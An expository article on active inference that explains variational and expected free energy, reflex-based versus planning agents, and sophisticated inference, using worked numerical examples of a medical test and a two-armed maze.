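# Active inference agents and planning over possible courses of action

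## What active inference is, and how an agent can act without planning

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from computational neuroscience. It describes an agent, whether an animal or a machine, as a system that has a probability model of its surroundings and acts so that its observations fit the model. Karl Friston of University College London and his colleagues developed the theory from the mid-2000s to explain how the brain works, and engineers have since applied it to robots. In active inference, the agent's goals are expectations within its model, whereas most theories of decision-making define a reward separately from the model. For example, an agent built to stay warm expects to be warm, and it moves when its sensor readings differ from that expectation.

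The term "active inference" covers two different kinds of model that start from the same mathematics. In the models that Friston's group published in 2009 and 2010, the agent predicts a sensation and something like a reflex makes the prediction come true, without the agent comparing options. In the later planning models, the agent works out what would follow from several courses of action, scores each one by a quantity called expected free energy, and then acts.

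### A model with two hidden states

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. "Hidden" means that the agent has to infer the state from what it observes. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026), an introduction for engineers, gives an example with two hidden states, ill and well, and one observation, a test result. The whole model consists of three probabilities: 1% of patients are ill, and the test comes out positive for 95% of the ill and 15% of the well.

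The model can generate patients and test results in the right proportions. Inference works in the other direction, from a test result to the probability of illness. For a positive result, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.0095 / 0.158, or about 6%. This is low because healthy people so outnumber sick people that most positive results come from healthy people.

This model does not yet include time or action. To add them, suppose that the patient's condition today depends on yesterday's condition and on the treatment, that each day's test reveals the condition imperfectly, and that the doctor must choose treatments knowing only the test results. The model is now a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of hidden states, actions that change them with certain probabilities, and observations that reveal them imperfectly. "Markov" means that the next state depends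 only on the present state and the action. A POMDP ordinarily includes a reward as well, but active inference replaces this with prior preferences, which are probabilities that the agent assigns to outcomes in advance. *Active inference and learning* builds on models of this kind and lists tasks to which researchers had already applied active inference, including waiting games, two-step mazes and trust games from behavioural economics. The models of 2009 and 2010 used continuous equations of motion rather than POMDPs.

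### Variational free energy

Bayes' rule is easy with two states and hopeless with many, because it needs the total probability of the observation, summed over everything that could have caused it. De Vries points out that a small model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, would already need a sum of 10^80 terms. The usual way round this is to start with some approximate belief and improve it. ("Belief" in this literature means a probability distribution and implies nothing about conscious conviction.) The score to improve is the variational free energy. For an observation o, a hidden state s and a belief q(s), it is

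F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ]

where p is the generative model and E_q an average taken over the belief. The same quantity splits in two other ways:

F = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s) ] − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ] = complexity − accuracy

F = −ln p(o) + KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ] = surprise + error of the belief

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is never negative. Complexity is therefore the distance that the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. De Vries's patient shows how they trade off. With natural logarithms, a positive test gives these values:

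| Belief that the patient is ill | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prior, unchanged) | 0 | −1.88 | 1.88 |
| 6% (Bayes' rule) | 0.06 | −1.79 | 1.85 |
| 95% (the test's hit rate, mistaken for the chance of illness) | 4.18 | −0.14 | 4.32 |

A belief of 95% accounts for the positive result best, but it moves so far from the prior that it scores worst overall. The belief given by Bayes' rule has the lowest possible free energy, 1.85, which equals the surprise of the observation, −ln 0.158. *The free-energy principle* (Friston, 2010) defines free energy as a measure that is always at least as great as the surprise. This quantity has no direct connection with the free energy of thermodynamics.

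So far the observation has stayed fixed while the belief changed, which is perception. An agent that can act has another way to lower free energy. *Predictions not commands* describes how the brain can either change its predictions to fit the input or change the input to fit the predictions. The complexity term does not contain the observation, so for a given belief, action can lower free energy only by improving accuracy, which means bringing about observations that the belief makes likely. Such an agent acts to change its observations, and it changes the world only when that is how to change them. Suppose the doctor keeps the prior belief of 1% and swaps the patient's sample for a healthy person's. If the new result comes back negative, free energy drops from 1.88 to 0.19, but the patient is no better.

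### The free energy principle is a different claim

The free energy principle is the general explanation of why anything should lower this quantity. People often use its name interchangeably with "active inference". But the principle is a claim about what persisting systems look like, while active inference, in the sense that matters for building agents, is a way of writing down models of such systems.

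Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, argue for the free-energy principle from the fact that an organism keeps to a small range of states, as a fish keeps to water. Its observations are therefore unsurprising on average over time. The organism cannot compute surprise directly, so it must limit surprise by minimizing free energy, which it can compute. Colleagues invariably object, they write, that a creature minimizing surprise should shut itself in a dark room. The three reply that animals do this when they go to bed, but cannot stay there indefinitely because they would become dehydrated, which is itself a surprising state.

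Later versions apply to any "thing" with a boundary, which they define statistically as a Markov blanket. This is a set of states that makes the inside and outside of a system conditionally independent, so once the blanket states are known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) divides the blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence.

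In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) liken the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. They see it as a general description of things defined in a particular way, not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They say it is probably not useful in itself, just as the principle of least action does not teach anyone to throw a ball. To get a falsifiable theory, someone has to commit to a specific generative model for a specific creature. De Vries cautions that reading a system's internal states as a belief about the outside is an interpretation, which the dynamics do not force. An engineer can therefore build an active inference agent without accepting the principle, and one cannot infer from the principle whether a given creature plans.

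### Movement as a prediction that a reflex fulfils

In the early models, an expectation moves a limb through a reflex in the spinal cord. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes the circuit. Receptors in the muscle send the spinal cord signals about the muscle's length and how fast it is changing. Fibres from the brain bring a prediction of those signals to the same place. The difference between the two drives a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. The contraction changes the signals until they match the prediction and the net force falls to zero. On this account, the brain sends a prediction of the sensations that the movement would produce, rather than an instruction to contract by a certain amount. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* calls these predictions set points for the reflex, a term from control engineering.

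*Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* puts the rule in one line:

da/dt = −∂F/∂a

Action, a, changes in whatever direction lowers free energy now. Because action affects free energy only through the senses, it does this by reducing the present mismatch between the felt and predicted position of the body. Parr and colleagues warn that "prediction" here means an estimate that runs alongside the data and need not concern the future. The models do represent velocities and accelerations, so they can project a short time ahead and compensate for delays in the nerves, but this does not involve weighing options. Nor does the scheme need the inverse model of optimal control theory, a separate device that works out which commands would achieve a goal, because the reflex does this.

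When the brain predicts a raised arm but the arm hangs down, perception should correct the false prediction before the reflex can raise the arm. Whether it does depends on precision, the confidence (technically, the inverse variance) that the model attaches to its expectations and to its sensory data. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel gave a simulated agent the firm expectation that it was moving along a Lorenz attractor, a looping chaotic path, in a world whose own dynamics would have brought it to rest. They set the standard deviation of the noise it expected in its motion at 0.00034, so small that evidence could hardly change the expectation. The agent instead acted to follow the loops, and stayed on course when an outside force pushed it.

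Parr and colleagues find some clinical support for precision. Damage to the tract from the cortex to the spinal cord leaves reflexes too brisk, which makes sense if the tract normally helps turn down their gain. They also note a competing account of spasticity after a stroke, in which the damage shifts the threshold length at which the muscle responds. An overactive reflex is consistent with both accounts, so the clinical signs support the general idea that reflexes have an adjustable setting more than they support precision in particular.

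### A car that had to reverse first

The main demonstration in the 2009 paper was the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A car must park at the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The task seems to require planning because the car must move away from the goal in order to reach it.

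Friston and colleagues solved it without one. They first designed an artificial landscape with extra forces, tuned by numerical optimisation so that a car would end up at the chosen spot from wherever it started. They put the agent in this landscape for 16 trials and pushed it about at random with its own actions switched off, so that it passively learned how cars move there. Then they removed the extra forces and switched action on. The agent still expected to move as it had in training, and it acted to correct the differences between its expected and actual movement. The car reversed, gathered speed, climbed the hill and stayed there, even in a simulated wind. As the researchers lowered the precision of the agent's expectations, it first rocked back and forth more cautiously than it needed to, then moved indecisively at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

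The experimenters supplied the foresight in this experiment. The agent's generative model, in their words, "has no notion of action", and it contains no comparison of reversing with going straight ahead. The detour came from the optimisation that shaped the training landscape, and the agent learned it as the way cars normally move. The experimenters also gave the agent the correct form of the equations, so it only had to learn their parameters. The simulation shows that reflexes with suitable expectations can carry out a roundabout solution that someone else has found.

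### Thermostats and tables

A thermostat works similarly. It compares a temperature reading with a set point and switches the heating on or off. The reflex arc differs mainly in that a model keeps changing the set point. Both are reactive, meaning they map the present input or state to an action without predicting the action's consequences.

Reinforcement learning offers a more capable reactive design, a table of learned action values. For every state and action, the table holds an estimate of the total reward that follows. The learner adjusts these estimates slightly after each attempt. To act, it looks up its present state and takes the action with the highest value. Unlike a thermostat, this design can account for delayed reward, so after enough attempts on the hill, the entry for reversing would be the highest in its row. Friston and colleagues wanted to do without such values and without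 the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states after it. In their scheme, negative free energy serves as value.

The table doesn't record why reversing is good. If the parking place moves, the car will keep heading for the old spot until many new attempts have corrected the numbers. The trained reflex has the same weakness, and the paper's method for changing an agent's behaviour is to expose it to a new environment so that it learns new expectations. A reactive agent can act well when the payoff comes late, provided that practice or a designer has accounted for the delay beforehand.

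Without that preparation, the agent cannot choose actions by their consequences, because free energy is a function of an observation, and tomorrow's observation does not exist yet. In the doctor's case, suppose that a treatment will make the patient feel worse tonight but will probably bring a cure within two days, while rest is comfortable tonight and seldom cures. A doctor who only tries to reduce tonight's mismatch between how the patient feels and how the patient ought to feel will always choose rest. To choose by consequences, the doctor needs a model that predicts the states and test results each option would lead to. Friston, Wiese and Hobson similarly distinguish systems whose beliefs are "of a reflexive, instantaneous sort" from systems with beliefs about the future, and they suggest that the difference is one of degree, on a spectrum from protozoa to people.

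### Treating the plan as an unknown

Once an agent has a forward model, it still needs a way to get a decision out of it. Planning as inference is the idea that the decision can come from the same calculation as perception. De Vries credits it to Attias (2003) and to Botvinick and Toussaint (2012). In its simplest form, the planner adds the sequence of future actions to the generative model as one more unknown, supposes that the desired outcome has occurred, and infers which sequence led to it:

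p(actions | goal) ∝ p(goal | actions) × p(actions)

Suppose the treatment cures the patient within two days with probability 0.8, rest does so with probability 0.2, and the doctor is initially equally likely to choose either. If the patient is well on the second day, the probability that the doctor chose the treatment is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. This is the same calculation as in the disease test, with an action in place of the disease. The discomfort of the first night doesn't lower this probability, because the calculation assumes only that the patient is well on the second day.

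The prior over actions can represent habit. If the doctor prescribes rest nine times in ten, the same calculation gives the treatment a probability of only 31%. The agent must still choose an action from these probabilities. In de Vries's account, it either takes the most likely next action or draws one at random from the inferred distribution, depending on the designer's choice. The simple form gives no separate credit for gathering information, such as ordering another test before treating, but expected free energy does.

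Three terms need defining because authors use them in more than one way. A policy is a candidate course of action, usually a sequence of future actions such as "treat today, test tomorrow". In the 2009 paper, as in control theory, a policy is instead a rule that turns the present sensory state into an action, so a thermostat has one. The planning horizon is the number of future steps over which the agent scores its policies. A counterfactual, in this literature, is a prediction of what the agent would observe under an action that it may never take, such as the prediction of how the illness would progress under rest, made by the doctor who treats. Philosophers and statisticians mostly use the word for what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

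This kind of planning has also been applied to the mountain car. *What is value* recasts the problem so that the agent already knows the constraints of its world and must infer what to do within a single trial. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* compares an agent with a planning horizon of 20 steps to a car that simply drives at the hill at full throttle. The full-throttle car stalled on the steepest part, while the planning agent inferred that it should go left, away from the goal, and then drove over the top. Its run looks much like that of the 2009 car, which had no plan, so the two designs can't be distinguished by their behaviour on a familiar hill. They would differ if the parking place changed, because the planner would need only a new preference, while the reflex-driven car would need retraining.

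## How an agent scores a course of action

A planning agent compares policies by their expected free energy, written G, where lower is better. A policy has a low G if the agent predicts that it will lead to preferred outcomes or to outcomes that reduce the agent's uncertainty about hidden states.

In a simple example, an agent is in a small maze with a left arm and a right arm. One is the food arm, and the agent initially assigns each a 50% probability of being it. The food arm delivers food 90% of the time and a shock the other 10%, and the other arm reverses these probabilities. The agent can also go to a cue that always shows correctly which arm is the food arm. With a planning horizon of one step, it has three policies: go left, go right, or go to the cue.

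### From belief to action

The calculation begins with a belief about the present state. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the simplest version, which is Bayes' rule at every time step t:

q(s_t) ∝ p(o_t | s_t) × Σ p(s_t | s_t−1, a_t−1) q(s_t−1)

The sum updates the previous belief to account for the action the agent took. The first factor then reweights the result by how well each state explains the newest observation. At the entrance to the maze, the agent has seen nothing informative, so its belief stays at 50/50.

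Next, the agent rolls its model forward under each policy π, first to the states it would reach and then to what it would observe there:

q(s_t+1 | π) = Σ p(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t) q(s_t)

q(o_t+1 | π) = Σ p(o_t+1 | s_t+1) q(s_t+1 | π)

The predicted probability of food in the left arm is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, and the probability for the right arm is the same. At the cue, the agent expects to read "left" or "right" with equal probability.

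The agent compares these predictions with its prior preferences. Suppose the designer gives food a weight of 2, a shock −2 and each cue reading 0. Raising e to the power of each weight and dividing by the total turns these into probabilities of 77.6% for food, 1.4% for a shock and 10.5% for each cue reading. Minus the natural logarithm of each is its cost, in nats: 0.254 for food, 4.254 for a shock and 2.254 for a cue reading. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A fair coin toss carries 0.693 nats, or one bit.)

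With p_C standing for the preferences, the score is

G(π) = − E[ KL[ q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ] ] − E[ ln p_C(o) ]

where both averages run over the observations that the agent predicts under the policy. The first average is the information gain, the distance that the agent expects its belief to move when the observation arrives. If the agent goes left and finds food, its belief that left is the food arm rises from 50% to 90%, and a shock would lower it to 10%. Either way the belief moves by 0.368 nats. The cue would move it to certainty, which is 0.693 nats.

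| Policy | Expected cost | Information gain | G | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 2.254 | 0.368 | 1.886 | 0.30 |
| Right arm | 2.254 | 0.368 | 1.886 | 0.30 |
| Cue | 2.254 | 0.693 | 1.561 | 0.41 |

All three policies tie on expected cost, because an even chance of food and shock averages out to the same as a cue reading. An agent that looked only at its preferences would therefore pick at random. The cue has the lowest G because it removes all of the uncertainty about the food arm, while visiting an arm removes about half.

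The last column comes from the softmax function, which gives each policy a probability proportional to e^−G. The agent draws a policy from these probabilities, carries out its first action, observes the result and starts again. Suppose it went to the cue and read "left". It is now certain that the food is in the left arm, so it can learn nothing more about the food's location under any policy, and G is just the expected cost: 0.654 for the left arm, 3.854 for the right arm and 2.254 for another look at the cue. The probabilities become 0.80, 0.03 and 0.16.

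*Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) describes the same loop for simulated rats in mazes. To score a policy, the agent needs a model of how actions lead to states and observations, a belief about where it is, and a belief about which outcomes are valuable. It adds up the policy's value over all future steps. Because it rescores its options after every observation, it may switch policies partway through.

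### Turning the scores into an action

An agent with a 16% chance of returning to a cue it has just read is rather indecisive. The usual remedy is to multiply G by a precision parameter, γ, before applying the softmax. At a precision of 8, the agent at the entrance chooses the cue 87% of the time, and once it has read the cue it almost always goes to the correct place. At a precision near zero, it chooses almost at random. Precision here is confidence about policies, whereas the precision that governed reflexes in the early models was confidence about sensations and movements.

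Some versions also multiply the softmax term by a habit, such as the doctor's habit of usually prescribing rest. If the agent's habit gives going left a probability of 0.6 and each of the other policies 0.2, then with precision back at 1 the agent goes left 56% of the time. It goes to the cue only 26% of the time, although the cue still has the best score.

Authors also differ on how to choose a single action when policies are several steps long. Van Oostrum and colleagues draw one whole policy, execute its first action and discard the rest. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action and take the action with the largest total. The two rules can give different results. Suppose a doctor gives "treat, then test" a probability of 0.4, and "rest, then test" and "rest, then treat"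 0.3 each. Under the first rule, the doctor treats 40% of the time. Under the second, the doctor always prescribes rest because the plans that begin with it total 0.6, even though the most probable single plan begins with treatment.

Scoring every policy soon takes a lot of computation. With three actions and ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent can stop evaluating a policy as soon as its score is much worse than the best found so far, much as people drop a line of thought when they foresee a large loss. They concede that this is not enough for long horizons, and they look to layered models, in which a slow level plans in large steps and a faster level fills in the details. The other common remedy is to leave most sequences off the agent's list of policies. In a game of 16 steps where the player can accept an offer only once, listing just the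 sequences with one acceptance cuts the number from 65,536 to 16. This works because the designer knows the rules of the game, but the agent cannot choose a policy that was left off the list.

### From keeping options open to gaining information

The 16-step game comes from Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*. The player holds a low offer and can accept it or wait for a higher one, at the risk of losing both. The paper does not yet use expected free energy. It scores a policy by the divergence between the final states that the agent can attain and the final states that it desires:

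ln P(π) = − γ KL[ P(s_T | s_t, π) ‖ P(s_T) ] + constant

Here s_T is the state at the end of the game, and P(s_T) holds the agent's goals. An agent of this kind wants its predicted distribution over endings to match its desired distribution, which is a different aim from making the single best ending as likely as possible. The negative divergence splits into two parts:

−KL = entropy of the final states + expected utility

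Utility is the log probability of a state under the goals, so it is never above zero. Friston and colleagues describe the entropy as an exploration bonus. The entropy dominates when the agent's goals are vague, so the agent keeps its options open, while utility dominates when the goals are specific.

In the 2013 scheme, the agent also infers its own precision, whereas economists usually estimate precision afterwards by fitting it to a person's choices. In the waiting game, precision equals 8 / (1 + the expected divergence). It is 8 when the agent expects to meet its goals exactly and 4 when it expects a divergence of one nat, so the agent chooses more decisively when its goals are within reach.

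This divergence does not favour the cue in the maze. If the four outcomes (food, shock and the two cue readings) count as the final states, each policy leads to two equally likely endings and gets the same entropy bonus of 0.693. Expected utility is also equal, so all three policies tie with a divergence of 1.561. The bonus measures only how varied the endings are, regardless of the cause. The endings at the cue vary only because the agent doesn't know which arm is the food arm, and reading the cue removes that uncertainty. The endings in an arm vary partly because of noise, since even an agent that knew which arm was the food arm could not be sure of getting food there.

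In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) introduced a score that separates extrinsic value from epistemic value. They assume that agents minimize expected free energy, and they split its negative into these two terms. Extrinsic value is expected log preference, and epistemic value is information gain. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. For an arm of the maze, that is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. For the cue, nothing is subtracted, so the information gain equals the full entropy of the predicted observations.

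According to the 2015 paper, this resolves the conflict between exploring and exploiting, because the agent gathers information until there is none left to gain and then pursues its preferences. The agent in the maze behaves roughly like this, but only because its preferences are mild. If food had a weight of 3 instead of 2, G would be 2.233 for an arm and 2.408 for the cue, and the agent would be more likely to gamble on either arm than to consult the cue.

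The information term can be read as curiosity, but the mathematics also allows other interpretations. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, a commentary on the 2015 paper, Ortega and Braun (2015) accept that such terms can work as exploration bonuses under certain conditions. They also offer an interpretation from the theory of bounded rationality, in which the terms represent the cost of processing information.

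### The same score as risk plus ambiguity

G has another common form, which is often easier to compute:

G(π) = KL[ q(o | π) ‖ p_C(o) ] + E[ H[ p(o | s) ] ] = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes that the agent predicts and the outcomes that it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy H of the observations when the hidden state is known, in other words the noise. In the maze the figures are:

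| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 1.561 | 0.325 | 1.886 |
| Cue | 1.561 | 0 | 1.561 |

The totals match the earlier ones. To see why, write the first form of G as a single average:

G(π) = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) − ln p_C(o) ]

If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, Bayes' rule says that q(s | o, π) = p(o | s) q(s | π) / q(o | π). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

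ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) = ln q(o | π) − ln p(o | s)

Substituting the right-hand side into the average gives two terms. The first, ln q(o | π) − ln p_C(o), averages to risk, and the second, −ln p(o | s), averages to ambiguity.

The step fails if the beliefs are only approximate. Suppose the agent would be only 90% sure after reading the cue, when it should be certain. The first form now gives the cue an information gain of 0.368 and a G of 1.886, the same as for an arm. The second form doesn't use the updated belief, so it still gives a G of 1.561. Programs that use approximate inference can therefore rank policies differently depending on which form they use.

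The risk term is the 2013 divergence, applied to outcomes. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) states that, in general, the expected free energy for a partially observed problem is the expected free energy for a fully observed problem plus ambiguity. In a fully observed world no state is hidden, so a cue would be pointless.

An observation can be unambiguous and still tell the agent nothing new. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because it is easier to see there. A blank wall in the maze would be as unambiguous as the cue, since it always looks the same, but the agent would learn nothing from it. The wall still scores worse than the cue on G. If the agent had the same preference for seeing the wall as for each cue reading, the wall's risk would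 be higher by 0.693, because all the predicted probability falls on one outcome for the wall but is spread over two for the cue.

Risk and ambiguity have counterparts in variational free energy, F, which is complexity minus accuracy. Friston and colleagues note that complexity becomes risk and accuracy becomes ambiguity (with the sign reversed), but that the two free energies are different kinds of quantity. An agent lowers F by changing its belief after an observation, whereas it lowers G by choosing a policy before the observation. A change of belief also enters F and G with opposite signs. When the agent reads the cue, its belief moves by 0.693 nats, which adds 0.693 to F as complexity. Before the agent read the cue, the same expected movement reduced the cue's G by 0.693. Researchers disagree about whether, and how, G follows from the principle of minimizing F.

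The designer also has to decide whether the preferences concern observations or hidden states. Swapping the patient's sample satisfies a doctor who prefers a negative test result, but not one who prefers a healthy patient. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues define risk over states and show that it equals risk over outcomes plus an extra term. This term measures how far what the agent would infer about the hidden state from an outcome differs from what its preferences imply about that state. The term is never negative, so for the same model, G is equal or lower when risk is defined over outcomes. They recommend the version over outcomes when the agent is still working out what the hidden states are, and they assume the extra term is small when they switch to it. This assumption fails for the doctor who swaps samples, because the doctor's preferences link a negative result with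 health, although the doctor knows that the result is not evidence about this patient.

### Learning how the world works

So far the agent has known how reliable the arms are and has been unsure only about which one is the food arm. An agent may also be uncertain about the probabilities in its model. Active inference usually represents these probabilities with counts. If the agent has counted nine deliveries of food and one shock from the food arm, it estimates the chance of food at 90%. The estimate is firmer when the total count is higher. Counts of 90 and 10 also give 90%, but they rest on ten times as many observations.

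The agent seldom knows which state it was in, so van Oostrum and colleagues describe a rule that divides each observation among the possible states. Suppose the agent enters the left arm without consulting the cue and finds food. It now believes with 90% probability that left is the food arm, so it adds 0.9 to the count for food from the food arm and 0.1 to the count for food from the wrong arm. The rule is an approximation, because simple counts cannot express the exact posterior belief.

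Since the agent can reduce this uncertainty by acting, its score needs another term. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* writes it as a second information gain, so that

G = − information gain about states − information gain about parameters − expected log preference

In this literature, the gain about states is called salience and the gain about parameters is called novelty; *Planning and navigation as active inference* uses the same terms. Suppose the agent has read the cue and knows which arm is the food arm, but has no experience of how reliably that arm delivers food. Its counts are then 1 for food and 1 for a shock, and it expects to learn 0.193 nats about the probability of food from one visit. After eight visits that all brought food, the counts are 9 and 1, and it expects to learn 0.042 nats from the next visit. At 90 and 10, it expects to learn 0.005. An arm's novelty falls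 with experience, even though the outcome of each visit is still uncertain.

The two terms matter at different times. If the food arm changes from day to day, the agent needs the cue every morning however well it knows the maze, so information about states keeps its value. The agent needs to learn how reliable the food arm is only once, because that knowledge stays useful. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds a third information gain for an agent that is unsure which of several whole models is correct. This leads the agent to seek observations that the models predict differently, much as a scientist picks the experiment that will separate two hypotheses.

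### How this differs from reinforcement learning

Papers on active inference often compare it with reinforcement learning, but a fair comparison has to specify which kind. *Active inference and learning* distinguishes model-free methods, such as the table of learned action values, from model-based methods, which compute values from a model of what actions lead to. A model-based learner in the maze would predict the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the active inference agent. Both plan, so the argument that active inference is better because it looks ahead holds only against model-free methods.

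The agent optimises G, which depends on its belief about the state of the world, whereas an ordinary value function assigns a number to the state itself. At the entrance to the maze, the left arm has a G of 1.886. After the agent has read "left" at the cue, the arm's G is 0.654, although the food has not moved. No function of the food's location alone could give both numbers. *Active inference and learning* gives the example of an owl hunting a mouse. An owl that knows where the mouse is should fly straight there, but one that doesn't should first fly to a high vantage point and look, even if the mouse is in the same place.

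Researchers in reinforcement learning can also handle this by treating the agent's belief as the state and defining the value function over beliefs, which turns the problem into a belief MDP (Markov decision process). *Active inference and learning* calls this solution elegant but objects that it can become intractable, because beliefs vary continuously and there are infinitely many of them. Active inference has a similar computational problem with its growing list of policies.

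A belief-based planner that maximized reward alone would also go to the cue if it looked two steps ahead, but only because the reading improves its later choice of arm. For the active inference agent, information lowers G whether or not it is useful. Suppose a second sign in the maze shows whether the experimenter is wearing a red or a blue coat. If the agent's model includes the coat's colour as a hidden state with equal odds, and its preferences treat these readings like the cue's, the sign scores the same as the cue. The reward-maximizing planner would ignore the sign, which is the right choice in this maze. In a less familiar setting, where nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter, the extra curiosity could help. The designer can also leave the coat out of the model, but that requires deciding beforehand what is relevant.

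Friston and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2025 paper, that "one cannot learn to be curious". They argue that information gain depends on the agent's beliefs, which change as it learns, so there is no fixed mapping from observations to G for a system to learn. This is a sound argument against a system that responds only to its present observation, because the maze entrance looks the same before and after the agent has learned where the food is. It does not rule out learning a mapping from the agent's beliefs, or from the whole history of observations used to compute them.

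Many reinforcement learners also receive an added reward for curiosity. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* acknowledges this long practice and presents active inference as a way to avoid such ad hoc bonuses. G has no separate weight for information, because one nat of information always offsets one nat of log preference, but the designer still sets the balance through the strength of the preferences. In the maze, the agent ranks the cue first when the weight for food is below about 2.65 and the arms first when it is above that. The designer has to choose this weight, just as a designer of reinforcement learners has to choose the size of a curiosity bonus.

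The most similar reinforcement learning methods differ from active inference by about one term. According to Da Costa and colleagues, control as inference minimizes risk but not ambiguity. In the maze, it would score all three policies equally, at 1.561. They also mention Hyper, which maximizes reward while reducing uncertainty about both states and parameters, so it is similar to G with its novelty term. Dropping parts of G yields older theories. Without the information terms, it becomes expected utility, and without the preferences, it becomes the criterion statisticians use to design informative experiments.

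The 2024 paper also claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets its assumptions can in theory be rewritten as active inference, with some implicit model and preferences that produce the same behaviour. If so, behaviour alone cannot show that an agent uses active inference. An experiment can only test a particular version of active inference, with its model and preferences fixed in advance, against a particular rival with the same knowledge of the task.

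## Plans that depend on what the agent will learn

So far the agent in the maze has looked one step ahead. To look further, the standard scheme scores each policy as a fixed list of actions. The agent replans after every observation, but when it chooses its first action, it scores that action as if nothing it learned could change the later ones. This undervalues information, which is useful mainly because it lets the agent act differently afterwards.

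### What the cue is worth over two steps

Suppose the agent in the maze now has two steps and the arms are absorbing, so once it enters an arm it stays there and the second step repeats the outcome of the first. The preferences and probabilities are the same as before.

| Plan | G of step 1 | G of step 2 | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm, then stay | 1.886 | 2.254 | 4.140 |
| Cue, then a fixed arm, whatever the cue shows | 1.561 | 2.254 | 3.815 |
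| Cue, then the arm it indicates | 1.561 | 0.654 | 2.215 |

Staying in an arm has an expected free energy of 2.254 at the second step, because food and a shock are equally likely and the agent learns nothing from a repeated outcome. Going from the cue to an arm chosen in advance has the same expected free energy, since that arm is wrong half the time. Going to the arm that the cue indicates yields food 90% of the time, so its expected free energy is only 0.654.

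The plan in the last row is a contingent plan, in which later actions depend on what the agent observes. A fixed planner considers only lists of actions, so it cannot consider this one. It therefore prefers the cue to an arm by only 0.325 nats, the difference in information gain at the first step. A contingent planner prefers the cue by 1.925 nats, and the extra 1.600 nats comes from going to the better arm.

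If there is no penalty for visiting the cue, the two planners behave identically. Both go to the cue and then to the arm it indicates, because the fixed planner replans after reading the cue. If the path to the cue is unpleasant and adds a penalty of 1 nat, they behave differently. The fixed planner scores going to the cue at 4.815 and going straight to an arm at 4.140. Lower scores are better, so it goes straight to an arm, where it gets food half the time. The contingent planner gives the arm the same score but scores the cue at 3.215, so it goes to the cue first and gets food nine times in ten.

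A common approximation scores each future step separately, so it counts another 0.368 nats of information for an arm at the second step. This lowers both fixed totals, to 3.772 and 3.447, but their difference is still 0.325.

The flaw also affects agents that place no value on gaining information. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. The plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half the time. A planner that commits to a fixed sequence of actions may therefore choose a long, safe detour, even though an agent that entered the short route would see which passage was open. Control engineers call this kind of planning open-loop, and planning that takes future observations into account closed-loop.

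### Planning over future beliefs

The best-known remedy comes from Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*. They take the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes a player who has beliefs about beliefs, such as what an opponent expects her to do. In sophisticated inference, the agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs. It predicts what it would observe after an action, what it would then believe, and how it would act on that belief.

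Let b be the agent's present belief, a an action, o an observation that might follow, and b′ the belief that the agent would hold after seeing o. The score of the action is then

G(b, a) = g(b, a) + Σ_o q(o | b, a) Σ_a′ q(a′ | b′) G(b′, a′)

Here g is the one-step score, made up of risk and ambiguity, and q(a′ | b′) is the probability that the agent would choose a′ if it believed b′. The same formula gives the G on the right-hand side, one step later, and the recursion continues until the horizon, where the second term drops out.

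To score the cue in the maze, the agent first predicts that the cue will read "left" or "right" with equal probability. After either reading, it would be certain that the food is in the arm shown. It scores the next actions under that belief, averages over the two readings, and adds the cue's own score of 1.561. The total depends on how the agent expects to choose later. If it expects always to take the best action, the total is 2.215. If it expects to choose by softmax with a precision of 1, it predicts that it will go back to the cue 16% of the time and to the wrong arm 3% of the time. The total then rises to 2.580, and the cue's advantage over an arm falls from 1.925 to 1.560, because the agent expects to act on the information less reliably.

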